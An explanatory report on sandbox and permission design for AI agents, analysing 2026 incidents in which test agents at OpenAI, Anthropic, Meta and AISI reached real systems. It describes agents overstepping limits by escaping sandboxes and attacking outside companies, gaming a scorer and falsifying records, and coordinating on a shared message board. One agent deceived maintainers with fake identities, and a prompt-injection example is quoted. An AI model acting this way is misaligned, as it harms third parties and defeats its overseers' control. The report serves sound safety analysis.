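# Sandboxing and Permission Design for AI Agents Given Broad Objectives

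## Agents, goals, sandboxes and permissions

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that reads its output and then runs commands, changes files or sends requests over a network. Sandboxing and permission design both limit what an agent can do. A sandbox is an execution environment that restricts which files, processes and networks the code inside it can access. A permission lets the agent perform a kind of action on a given resource, such as reading a calendar or writing to a database. Computer scientists worked out the principles behind both in the 1970s and 1980s, for ordinary programs. Agents have made these principles contentious again, especially since July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Much of the debate since then has been about whether the agents' environment or the model was at fault.

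The trouble begins with broad objectives, which are goals that leave the choice of means largely to the agent. Telling an agent to make a failing test pass is a broad objective because it specifies only the result, whereas telling it to replace one named line in one named file also specifies the means. Objectives can be more or less broad, and customers pay for agents that can handle broad ones. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), a policy paper from the developer of the Claude models, defines an agent as a model that decides for itself how to achieve what users want, rather than following a fixed script as older software would.

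### One turn of the loop

The programmer Simon Willison defines an agent built on a large language model (LLM) this way: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts this definition because it identifies an agent's parts: a model that selects actions, tools that carry them out, and a loop that repeats both steps.

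Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, shows how the parts fit together. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes its inner workings. Suppose a user types "make the failing test pass". The harness, which is everything around the model that makes it an agent, first assembles a prompt and sends it to the model. The prompt contains standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the sandbox, the name of the folder the agent is working in, and finally the user's sentence.

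The model returns only text, which is either a closing message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command to display the test file. Nothing happens in the environment, meaning the machines, networks, services and credentials that the agent can act on, until the harness runs the requested command. The harness then appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. With the test file in its prompt, the model may next request a command to view the code under test, then one to change it, then one to run the test again. The turn ends when the model returns a message instead of a request.

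Bolin notes that one turn can contain hundreds of tool calls, and the user has specified none of them. Harnesses therefore usually cap the number of steps, the running time or the cost, according to *Externalization in LLM Agents*, a review by Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026). These caps limit how long the agent works but not which methods it uses.

The terms "agent" and "harness" don't have settled definitions. Bolin uses both for the same thing. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) counts tools as part of the harness, but the company's policy paper, published the following week, lists them separately. In this report, "harness" includes the tools, and "agent" means the model and harness running together.

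### Stated and enforced limits

Suppose an agent working on a shared code repository has a credential that lets it push (upload its changes to the copy everyone uses), but its instructions include "Do not push." This instruction is a stated limit, a restriction in words that the agent can disregard. If the model produces a push command anyway, the harness runs it and the server accepts the change because the credential is valid. With a read-only credential, the server would reject any push. That is an enforced limit, one that software or hardware outside the agent's control imposes.

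Limits stated in a prompt are easy to confuse with limits enforced by a sandbox because the two often appear together. Codex describes its sandbox in the prompt, so the model is told about a limit that the sandbox also enforces. But the sandbox covers only the shell tool, through which the agent runs commands, so a sandboxed agent can still have tools that the sandbox doesn't restrict. Bolin points out that external tools added by a user must enforce their own limits.

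Pirch and colleagues found a similar gap in a family of popular personal assistants modelled on OpenClaw, an open-source agent. These assistants keep their security guidance in text files that the model reads at the start of each session. Pirch and colleagues class such files as suggestions, which later text can override. Training a model to obey is a stronger measure than asking it to, but it still doesn't guarantee obedience. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) likens using a model to control access to using a lock that fails one time in 100, because an attacker needs only one failure. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* similarly distinguishes measures applied to the model, which shape what an agent tends to do, from boundaries in the environment, which set what it can reach.

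Stated limits are still worth writing. Agents follow them much of the time, and they put on record what the owner wanted.

### Routes to a goal

A little set notation makes the danger precise. Call any sequence of actions that an agent might take a route. Let S be the set of routes that satisfy the goal, by whatever check decides that the task is done. Let I be the routes that the person who set the task would accept. Let O be the routes that no enforced limit closes. The dangerous routes are then

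D = (S ∩ O) \ I

or, in words, the routes that reach the goal, are open, and are not intended. A route outside S does harm only by accident or error, since it does not bring the agent nearer its goal. A route outside O fails when the agent tries it. Stated limits do not appear in O at all. They tell the agent something about I.

Suppose a program contains a function that reads dates, and it wrongly rejects 29 February 2028. One test checks that date and fails. An engineer wants to measure what an agent can work out unaided, so she tells it to make the failing test pass. When the agent finishes, the harness sends the code to the company's build server, a shared machine that runs the tests, and the task counts as done if the server shows a pass.

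She considers two sandboxes. In the tight one, the agent can write only to the source code folder, cannot read the repository's history, and has no network access. In the loose one, it can read and write the whole repository and use the network, and someone has left an access token for the build server on the machine. Each of the six routes below produces a pass.

| Route | Intended? | Tight sandbox | Loose sandbox |
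|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the leap-year rule in the function | Yes | Open | Open |
| Add a line that returns the expected answer for that one date | No | Open | Open |
| Rewrite the test to expect the wrong answer | No | Closed | Open |
| Change the settings so that a skipped test counts as a pass | No | Closed | Open |
| Copy the correction from a later version in the repository's history | No | Closed | Open |
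| Use the token to alter the result on the build server | No | Closed | Open |

D has one member with the tight sandbox and five with the loose sandbox. The model, the goal and the engineer's wishes are the same in both columns.

Now widen the goal and keep the loose sandbox. The engineer asks instead for tonight's build to show no failures. Since the leap-year test is the only one failing, every route to the old goal also reaches the new one. Others join them: the agent can delete the test, or point the build at last week's code, from before anyone had written it. D grows from five members to seven though nobody has touched the sandbox. (The tight sandbox would keep both of the new routes shut.)

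No permission can separate the honest correction from the line that returns a canned answer, because both need write access to the same file and permissions distinguish only actions and resources, not purposes. A better check, such as one that tests further dates the agent never sees, would remove the canned answer by shrinking S without changing O. Copying the correction from the history is unintended only because the engineer is measuring skill. If she had only wanted working code, copying it would have been good practice, so what belongs in I depends on facts about her that are not recorded on the machine.

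Tightening the sandbox also has a drawback that the table doesn't show. Suppose the true cause is an outdated library, and the right repair is to download a new version. The tight sandbox blocks the download but still allows the canned answer, so the agent can succeed only in a wrong way. A broad goal makes this more likely, because its author seldom knows in advance what the right repair will need. How to set permissions without that knowledge is a separate question.

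The set D describes what the surroundings allow. It does not measure how likely an agent is to take a dangerous route, which depends on the model's habits, or whether the agent can find the route, which depends on its skill. Anthropic reports that its more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected paths to a goal, often around restrictions that nobody had thought to write down. In its examples, which resemble those in the table, Claude models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task, searched a repository's history for the answers to a coding test, and recognised the benchmark they were taking and decrypted its answer key. A sandbox can therefore leave the same routes open from one year to the next while models become able to use more of them.

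### Confinement, least privilege and the confused deputy

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer could run someone else's program on private data and be sure that the program would not pass the data to anyone else. Besides the obvious leaks through files and messages, he described subtler ones. A program can encode information in the bill it sends, or slow the machine down in a pattern that another program can read. Total isolation, under which the confined program calls no other program, would be sufficient, but Lampson judged it "quite impractical", since even ordinary requests to the operating system can leak data. He proposed instead that any program a confined program calls must be either trusted or confined as well. He thought a trustworthy supervisor was feasible, but doubted that anyone could rigorously list every channel in a system of even moderate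 complexity. For channels that were impractical to close, he suggested limiting their capacity.

Lampson's rule about called programs applies directly to an agent with an unsandboxed tool, but his problem covers only leaks. He noted that a program can also injure its customer by not performing as advertised, and set this aside as having no general technical solution short of certifying the program. An agent that reaches its goal by an unintended route is closer to this second kind of injury. Lampson took some comfort in the fact that a program that fails to perform leaves evidence in its incorrect output, but an agent that rewrites the test produces a passing result instead.

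Least privilege is the principle that a program should hold only the permissions its current task needs. Its classic source is Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. In the date function example, the principle supports the tight sandbox. The repair does not need the token, so the sandbox should not contain it. The principle assumes that someone can specify which permissions the task needs.

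A confused deputy is a program that holds authority from more than one source and uses the wrong one. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had licence to write usage statistics in its own directory, which also held the company's billing records, and it would write debugging output to any file the user named. When a user named the billing file, the operating system allowed the compiler to open it because of the licence, and the debugging output overwrote the bills. The code was correct when written. Hardy traced the fault to the granting of the licence, because the compiler then had authority from two sources and no way to indicate which it was using. His remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it, so that a program cannot name a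 file under one authority and open it under another.

Agents make these ideas harder to apply, especially least privilege. The developer of a phone app picks its permissions before anyone installs it, and a reviewer can read the code to see whether the app needs them. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that an agent has no fixed program to read, because it in effect writes a new one for every task. In their example, a user asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing code, that the work is finished. The right policy lets the agent open that page and write in that comment box, but touch nothing else in the user's account. Nobody could have written that policy before the request arrived. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the policy has to change after the agent has already read text from strangers. With a broader request, such as "make the failing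 test pass", even a careful reader cannot tell from the wording whether the work needs the source code, the settings or a download.

Confinement applies better to agents in one respect, because Lampson meant it for an arbitrary program and it doesn't require predicting what the program will do. It is harder to maintain when the agent has to be useful, because each connection to a website, a mailbox or a build server is a call to an outside service, and few of those services are either trusted in Lampson's sense or confined.

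### Reward hacking, misalignment and prompt injection

Reward hacking is earning a good score in a way that the scorer accepts but its designer did not intend, such as rewriting the test. In the notation above, a reward hack is a member of D when an automatic check determines what belongs to S.

Misalignment is a model's tendency to act against what its developers or users intend, as distinct from a fault in its surroundings. Investigators can find a reward hack in a log, but they have to infer misalignment, preferably from behaviour in many settings, because a single log rarely settles the question. An agent that rewrites a test may have had no indication that the test was off limits. If its instructions said "do not edit the tests" and it edited them anyway, the case for misalignment is stronger, so a stated limit provides useful evidence even when it doesn't prevent the action. Anthropic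 files both kinds of incident under "model misbehavior", by which it means harmful actions that no one asked for. This category is broader than misalignment because it also includes honest misreadings.

Prompt injection, by contrast, starts with an outsider who hides instructions in material that the agent will process, and the agent follows them. Anthropic gives the example of an agent searching a user's inbox, where one email contains an instruction to ignore previous instructions and forward the last ten messages to a stranger. The agent is Hardy's confused deputy because it acts on the outsider's text with the user's authority to send mail.

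Filtering out every outside instruction would not solve the problem, because agents need some of them. A tool's documentation, for example, rightly tells the agent how to behave. An agent summarising one GitLab issue may learn from the page that the issue depends on another, and sensibly summarise both. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish this from an attack by where the text came from and how far it changes the task.

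In the failing test example, someone might plant a comment in the repository instructing any agent that reads it to send the access token to an outside address. Doing so would serve that person's goal and would not help the test pass. By contrast, an agent that uses the token to alter the build server's result is still doing what the engineer asked, but by a means she would have forbidden.

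## How OpenAI's test agents came to break into Hugging Face

From 11 to 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI had set them exercises on different software, in sandboxes with no direct connection to the internet. Two accounts of how the agents got from the sandboxes into Hugging Face came out on 26 August. One is OpenAI's technical report on its own investigation. The other, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), is by two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI let the three read the agents' records at its offices.

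The exercises came from a public benchmark. *ExploitGym* (2026) describes its 898 tasks, which are built from real vulnerabilities in ordinary programs, the V8 browser engine and the Linux kernel. Each task gives the agent a target program and a vulnerability in it, which the agent has to use to break in. To prove that it has succeeded, the agent retrieves a flag, a piece of data that the target's defences protect. OpenAI ran the tasks without the filters that block hacking requests in its products, because it wanted to measure its models' full hacking ability. METR estimates that about 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to persist and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

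### Blocked tasks in May

Agents often need to install software packages, so OpenAI ran a copy of Artifactory, a program that stores packages and fetches new ones from outside. OpenAI's sandboxes shared this server, and many used the same credentials for it.

The events that led to the intrusion began two months earlier, during training. On 8 May, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible task: it had to complete a spreadsheet from documents stored online, but it had no internet access. After reasoning at length, the agent tried to make the package server reach the documents. The attempt failed but left a file on the server.

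Four days later another agent lacked a protein database file it needed for its task. It guessed that agents elsewhere might have the file, and left them a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents came across such notes on 13 May and began to leave their own. The shared credentials already let agents write to the server, so they could use it as a message board without exploiting any flaw in it.

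By 26 May, agents had found a flaw that gave them internet access, partly with the help of other agents' posts. At about that time, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the board and agents reaching the internet when they should not have. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

### The alert of 27 June and the restart

On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym used another unknown flaw to become administrators of the package server. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced this to the ExploitGym test and saw that agents were using the package server as a message board and to reach other machines. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

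The activity continued for another week, until the agents' traffic brought the server down late on 4 July. This time responders found the unauthorised administrator account and took the server offline. Over the next day they removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable functions and limited what agents could request. They also moved to a fresh copy of the server, which erased the notes. They reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.

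According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detection and response did not yet realize that agents had built a message board, or understand what their communication meant. Responders thought the problem was a compromised server, and the repair addressed that. It did not change the impossible tasks, the large budgets or the scoring method, and agents in separate sandboxes still shared one server.

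### From the restart to the intrusion

Just after midnight (UTC) on 8 July, agents reached the internet again through the rebuilt server. By that afternoon, some were also leaving messages on the server, which they could do with the minimal rights an agent needs to install packages.

The main board dates from about 23:00, and METR traced it to a single agent. That agent had concluded that its task was impossible because nothing in the target program used the output of the bug it had to exploit. It noticed that other agents were using the same server and asked them for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood investigator, writes that within four hours the agents had a universal cheat, which let them work out the flag for any task without breaking into the target.

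The agents had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the scorer to check how each agent had obtained its flag and to fail any that had not used the specified vulnerability, so they did not simply submit the flags. Over the following days, agents on the board put much of their effort into getting past the check they expected. They tried to swap their targets for easier ones, falsify the records of their own actions, and interfere with the scorer itself. One agent with a large remaining budget handed out hundreds of assignments. It also had others recruit agents near the end of their budgets for experiments likely to ruin the recruits' own tasks.

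On 9 July, two agents independently broke out of their sandboxes into the virtual machines that hosted them. OpenAI's network controls stopped one of them from reaching the internet directly, so it went through the package server. Agents also took over a sandbox that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left reachable from the internet. They used it as their base for work outside OpenAI.

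The agents were interested in Hugging Face because it hosts models and datasets, which might include solutions or records of earlier attempts at the same tasks. On 10 July an agent found credentials for 14 Hugging Face accounts in a public dataset and posted them to the board. Early on 11 July it found a way to make a Hugging Face production server disclose confidential files, and hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in. At about 16:00 another agent ran its own commands on one of the company's servers. Less than 13 hours later, agents had administrator-level access to several clusters of machines. By the end they had run code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

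METR counts about 1,200 agents on the main board, more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents in the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part, though some perhaps only briefly. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in the test. If that means at least 20,000, no more than about 6% used the board.

A large share of the agents stopped simultaneously at about 01:30 on 12 July. METR suspects that an outside process killed them but does not know which one. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

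### How OpenAI found out

On 16 July, Hugging Face announced an intrusion. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.

On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by accounts connected with the package server. ExploitGym agents were now breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure, some of them with keys that earlier agents had left behind. Responders began stopping the test that day. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's package server in its investigation.

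OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July, 23 days after the alert that had not led anyone to stop the test. The company had recognized the agents as its own nine days after the first theft from a production server. In late August it was still working on a new procedure for escalating such warnings.

### Tasks with no permitted solution

OpenAI found that no model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22% of them. Yet those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. If the 93% counts distinct tasks, a never-solved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved:

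(0.93 ÷ 198) / (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

Because the 93% is rounded, this figure could be anywhere from 44 to 51. Under the same assumption, agents discussed at most 212 tasks, including no more than about 15 of the 700 solved ones. If OpenAI instead counted mentions, the ratio compares how often agents mentioned each kind of task, which is weaker evidence because a few busy teams could account for many of the mentions.

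A task that no model has solved may still be possible. METR reports that ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible, because the named vulnerability does not allow a break-in. This is often hard to tell in advance. The estimate amounts to 270–360 tasks, well above the 198 unsolved ones, so either it is too high or OpenAI's records contain correct answers to impossible tasks. The latter could easily happen, because OpenAI's scorer checked the flag and not the method.

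When a task is impossible, S (the routes that satisfy the goal) and I (the routes its author would accept), as defined in the previous section, have no member in common. The agent can only fail or take a route that nobody intended, so every open route to a passing score is dangerous.

### Budgets, the shared server and the message board

OpenAI gave some of its test agents far more reasoning tokens, the units of text in which a model works through a problem, than its products allow. An agent with an impossible task and only an hour to work on it would probably have run out of time. OpenAI reports that participation in the message board rose with reasoning effort. This could be because an agent that runs for days has more opportunities to come across the board, so it does not show that more effort made the model more inclined to cheat. Long budgets did make the larger projects possible. Some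 agents lasted long enough to direct the work of others, and agents nearing the end of their budgets handed over their notes.

The scoring gave the agents their reason to continue. Only a matching flag earned credit, so a careful demonstration that the vulnerability could not be exploited would have earned none.

The package server, Artifactory, was the clearest engineering fault. OpenAI had blocked the sandboxes from the internet but let them call a service that could reach it and was not secure enough to trust. Lampson's rule about called programs forbids this. The server was also a confused deputy, because it used its own internet access on behalf of agents that had none. Removing the shared credential in July did not solve this, because Artifactory did not hide one user's activity from another.

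An escape became a mass attack because agents found one another. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of 20,000 isolated agents has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9999^20,000, or about 86%. An escape of this kind would involve two or three agents if they were truly isolated, but if they share a message board, every agent that reads it can follow. After one agent found the Hugging Face credentials, they spread through the board, and hundreds of agents used the access that followed. METR also thinks the agents using the board reached results that even very long-lived single agents probably could not have, because some experiments needed one agent willing to sacrifice its own task and others to observe the result.

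OpenAI had seen parts of the July incident before. According to its own chronology, blocked tasks, notes to other agents and escapes through the package server had occurred together in May, in training runs unrelated to ExploitGym. The July combination was larger and involved a test of hacking, but the May runs make it hard to accept OpenAI's description of the incident as an outlier, produced by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents.

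### A limit that nobody enforced

OpenAI gave its agents narrow instructions, not a broad goal with the means left open. METR found that OpenAI told each agent to use only the specified vulnerability against its target, and warned that any other approach would fail. The agents could decide only how to exploit that vulnerability. Attacking Hugging Face was plainly outside the task, and many agents acknowledged this in their reasoning.

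But nothing in the environment confined an agent to the specified vulnerability, and the scorer would have accepted a flag from any source. METR believes agents could have earned full marks with the flags they worked out on the first night.

The agents wrongly believed that the scorer enforced the stated limit, and they spent days looking for ways to appear to comply. Had the instructions never mentioned the method, some of these agents might have submitted their flags on 9 July and stopped. The test would then have produced false scores, but perhaps no intrusion. This is speculation, but it is a reason to consider that a written restriction might do harm.

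The limit also makes it harder to blame the break-in on the breadth of the goal alone. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's public summary, calls the agents' actions misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. For the agents with impossible tasks, however, those goals conflicted, because OpenAI had asked for a flag and forbidden every means of getting one. An agent that respected the restriction could only fail, and although OpenAI would have wanted that outcome, nothing in the scoring reflected it.

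### What the agents were looking for

OpenAI and the outside investigators disagree about why the agents went to Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, and that stealing answers was secondary.

METR's evidence comes from 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment, on the morning of 11 July. An AI model read their transcripts and listed the motives each agent expressed. It found that 97 expressed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other agents' attempts, so at least 86 expressed both. When asked to choose one main motive for each agent, the model chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. METR did not check these labels in detail and says the two motives were often hard to tell apart. Many agents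 had no definite plan and only hoped to find something useful to share.

METR's explanation fits the order of events better. The agents could already produce any flag, and many were confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution, so an answer key was of limited use to them. They lacked a way past the check they imagined. If the agents wanted answers, OpenAI could have removed their reason to break in by using tasks whose solutions exist nowhere online, but new tasks would not have helped if the agents wanted to understand the scorer and remained unsure how it would judge them.

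### The limits of the outside investigation

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, in three visits between late July and mid-August. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly everything the investigators read dates from 7 July or later. OpenAI's own account is therefore the only source for what happened in May and for the decision to let the test continue after 27 June. By agreement, the investigators did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, or the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. METR and OpenAI wrote their reports separately, and METR did not see OpenAI's before publication.

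The records for the week of the attack are much better. OpenAI initially supplied about 285 transcripts that it had selected, which covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. It also handed over the contents of the main message board, and on the third visit it provided more transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300. To test whether anything large was still missing, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for their authors. They found the exact action behind 93 and a likely author for six more.

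Reading the transcripts was the harder problem, because many run to millions of tokens. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, did most of the reading. METR says the model made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. METR also cannot rule out deliberate deception. About 7% of the transcripts contain results that the agents had faked, although the fakes METR found were small and obvious tests. The investigators could not run the research model to see how it behaved under other conditions.

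OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report and allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. METR says these limits left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where it states otherwise. It also admits that while drafting and editing, it kept in mind the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, but it stands by its findings.

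The figures of 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages are therefore more reliable than the figure of 700 attackers. They come from direct searches of the records, while the 700 depends on GPT-5.6 Sol's judgement of what counted as taking part.

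## Security tests that gave agents the live internet

OpenAI's agents had to get out of a network that OpenAI had meant to keep closed before they could reach Hugging Face. In several other security tests in 2026, agents attacked real organisations without having to escape, because they already had internet access. Irregular, a security company, had built the environments for most of these tests, and the people running those tests thought the machines were offline. In the remaining test, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately left internet access on.

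### A test network that was online by mistake

Irregular tests unreleased models for AI developers. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes a typical job as thousands of simulated attacks, with results due in two to three days. Anthropic's and OpenAI's incidents occurred during capture-the-flag exercises. As in ExploitGym, the agent had to retrieve a flag, but this time from a machine on a fictional company's network. Both developers' models had been told they had no internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) blames the live connection on a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, and reports that neither company knew of it until late July.

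"You have no internet access" describes the environment but doesn't forbid using the internet, and here the description was false. An agent that finds a working connection can conclude that the prompt is wrong or that the connection is part of the simulation. Test designers deliberately add realistic details, which makes the second conclusion easier to believe. Anthropic's prompts also didn't state which systems were in scope. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to phrase boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as descriptions of the test.

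Most of the known attacks came from one scenario, in which a malicious employee at a medium-sized company wanted data from a production database. Irregular's engineers invented the company's name and believed no real business used it, but they had missed a little-known domain with that name. They gave the agent the target's name and its internal addresses on the test network. Most runs stayed inside the simulation, but in a handful, several Irregular customers' models attacked the real domain, which lacked common security practices and was easy for most frontier models to exploit.

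The real company's servers held no flag, so breaking into them could not have completed the exercise. The attack was therefore outside S, the routes that satisfy the goal. The harm resulted from the agents' mistake about which routes led to the flag and the testers' mistake about which routes were open.

### Anthropic's seven runs

Anthropic began searching its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. The search covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have got online. By 24 July the company had found three incidents across six runs, and it published them on 30 July. The two victims it had managed to reach by then had not noticed the intrusions.

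On 9 September Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January 2026. Its first search, which relied on an AI agent, had missed the incident because it overlooked a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. The corrected total is seven runs by four models, each lasting about 10 to 34 hours. As in OpenAI's ExploitGym test, the models ran without filters against hacking.

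Claude Opus 4.7 received the scenario in which the simulated target shared its name with a real company. In four runs it had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and attacked that instead. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. According to the September account, it also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In all four runs the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but this never led it to stop. It assumed that the company was in scope because the exercise network could reach it and the names matched, and it rarely questioned this assumption.

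In a different scenario, Claude Mythos 5 planned to publish a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, expecting the fictional company's staff to install it. The run lasted 1,881 actions. The model got online at action 30, using credentials it had found in the exercise, and settled on its plan before action 70. Publishing required a PyPI account, which required an email address, and the email providers it tried wanted a phone number. The model spent hundreds of actions on these obstacles and looked for money to pay for a number. It published the package at about action 1,400, and PyPI's security systems removed it around an hour later.

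Fifteen real systems installed and ran the package. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security vendors, which install new packages in sandboxes to examine them. One vendor's scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter the vendor's live database. The vendor had isolated the suspicious code in a sandbox that also held working credentials for another system. Mythos 5 was preparing another malicious package when the session timed out.

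Early on, at action 81, the model had written that PyPI's defences against bots seemed like the real internet. At action 82 it reasoned that publishing to the real PyPI would be an actual attack and "NOT okay", but then decided that the internet was simulated. Its reasons were poor. It did not recognise the authorities behind the sites' security certificates, which were genuine, and it took the date, 2026, as proof of a simulation. When the vendors' scanners installed its package, it treated them as part of the simulation too.

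Anthropic later tested whether the model could have recognized that the systems were real. It showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result from the run without the surrounding context, and the copies classified 79% of the results as coming from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly labelled only about 1% that way. Anthropic also paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model had committed to the plan, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might. By the time it published the package, almost none did.

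An unreleased research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, worked on its assigned target until the test environment automatically shut that target down after 24 hours. The model went looking for the missing target and ended up on the internet. It spent about 50,000 tokens working out whether what it had found was real. The security certificates were genuine, but some replies came back implausibly fast, and the model concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet. It then mistook unrelated companies' machines for other competitors' targets, broke in, downloaded files and installed a remote-control script. Near the end it saw a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

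In July Anthropic cautiously took this run as a sign that newer models behave better, but its own replays have since weakened that interpretation. When Anthropic restarted the model from the point where the model had recognised the company, it called off the attack within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts. The model might still have stopped later, because a small chance of stopping at each step can add up over a long run.

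Anthropic has examined the January incident less closely. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, couldn't, and then broke into outside systems. A model that is willing to stop still needs the harness to give it a way to do so.

The July report had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure, largely because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. Anthropic now says it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about what Claude believed from what Claude wrote, and attributes part of the behaviour to misalignment.

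These incidents were rare. Irregular puts them at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, and Anthropic's July figures work out to about 1 in 23,500 runs. But these rates count every run, including those in which the agent never reached the internet. The chance that an agent that does reach it will attack a real system could be far higher. The incidents were hard to catch because they were rare and because, according to Irregular, they usually came after hundreds of turns, in logs where the permitted activity already looks like an attack.

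### OpenAI, Meta and Google

Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that OpenAI's models had been affected too, and OpenAI (2026) made this public on 4 August. As with Opus 4.7, the fictional target shared its name with a real domain. The model exploited what seems to have been a basic vulnerability in the real website, then found and used credentials to operate it. OpenAI says the model mistook the site for part of the simulation, but does not name the model or say whether it noticed the mistake or stopped.

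Irregular maintains that every later disclosure concerns the issue Anthropic reported on 30 July, and that this issue came from a single scenario. That description fits the incident involving the company name, but it is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's account that the package upload and the search for the missing target took place in separate scenarios. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, noted that Irregular had not disclosed the total number of incidents.

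Meta disclosed its incident on 5 August. Two days later the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) published a letter to Mark Zuckerberg that identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1. According to ComplexDiscovery, Meta confirmed that a misconfiguration by its evaluator had given the model internet access and that the model had exploited a weakness at an undisclosed company. The Information, a technology news site, reported that the model had also altered the company's internal environment, but Meta had not confirmed this. Meta had not released a full incident report, so it is unclear what instructions the model had or whether it recognised that its target was real.

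Google has had agent security incidents as well, which *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) groups with those at OpenAI and Anthropic.

### An open connection at the UK AI Security Institute

Between 25 and 28 July, AISI ran seven models 122 times on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. AISI's *Incident Report* states that virtual machines separated the agents from the institute's other systems, and that no agent tried to break out of them. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and switched off the developers' hacking filters here too.

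The agents had to compromise three connected environments and retrieve a final flag. OpenAI reports that the prompt listed the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but gave no rules for using the internet. AISI concedes that it also did not tell the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such an instruction. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no solution within its scope. The prompt's flaws cannot fully explain the agents' behavior, since agents sometimes behaved the same way when they had all the instructions they needed.

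AISI catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. The most serious came from an agent running on Mythos 5. It searched GitHub for words connected with the exercise and found a real open-source project that it mistook for part of the range. It submitted a malicious code change, invented people to vouch for it, and wrote to the maintainers under false names. It also planted hidden instructions for AI coding assistants. When another user warned publicly that the change contained malware, the agent denied it, edited its earlier activity to look harmless, and posted a supposedly independent review from a second account.

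A maintainer refused the change. A member of the public who distrusted the code opened it in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly gained access to that environment. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

One agent also left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it left behind. Anthropic stressed in its September assessment that Claude never tried to conceal its actions or coordinate with other agents. The assessment covers only the four incidents in Irregular's environments, however, and an agent running on one of the same models did conceal its actions at AISI.

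On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team ended every run within an hour. The alert came from general security monitoring, and the evaluation had no monitoring of its own. Willison (2026) was surprised that AISI had not restricted the network at all, and thought real attacks were entirely predictable once the filters were also off.

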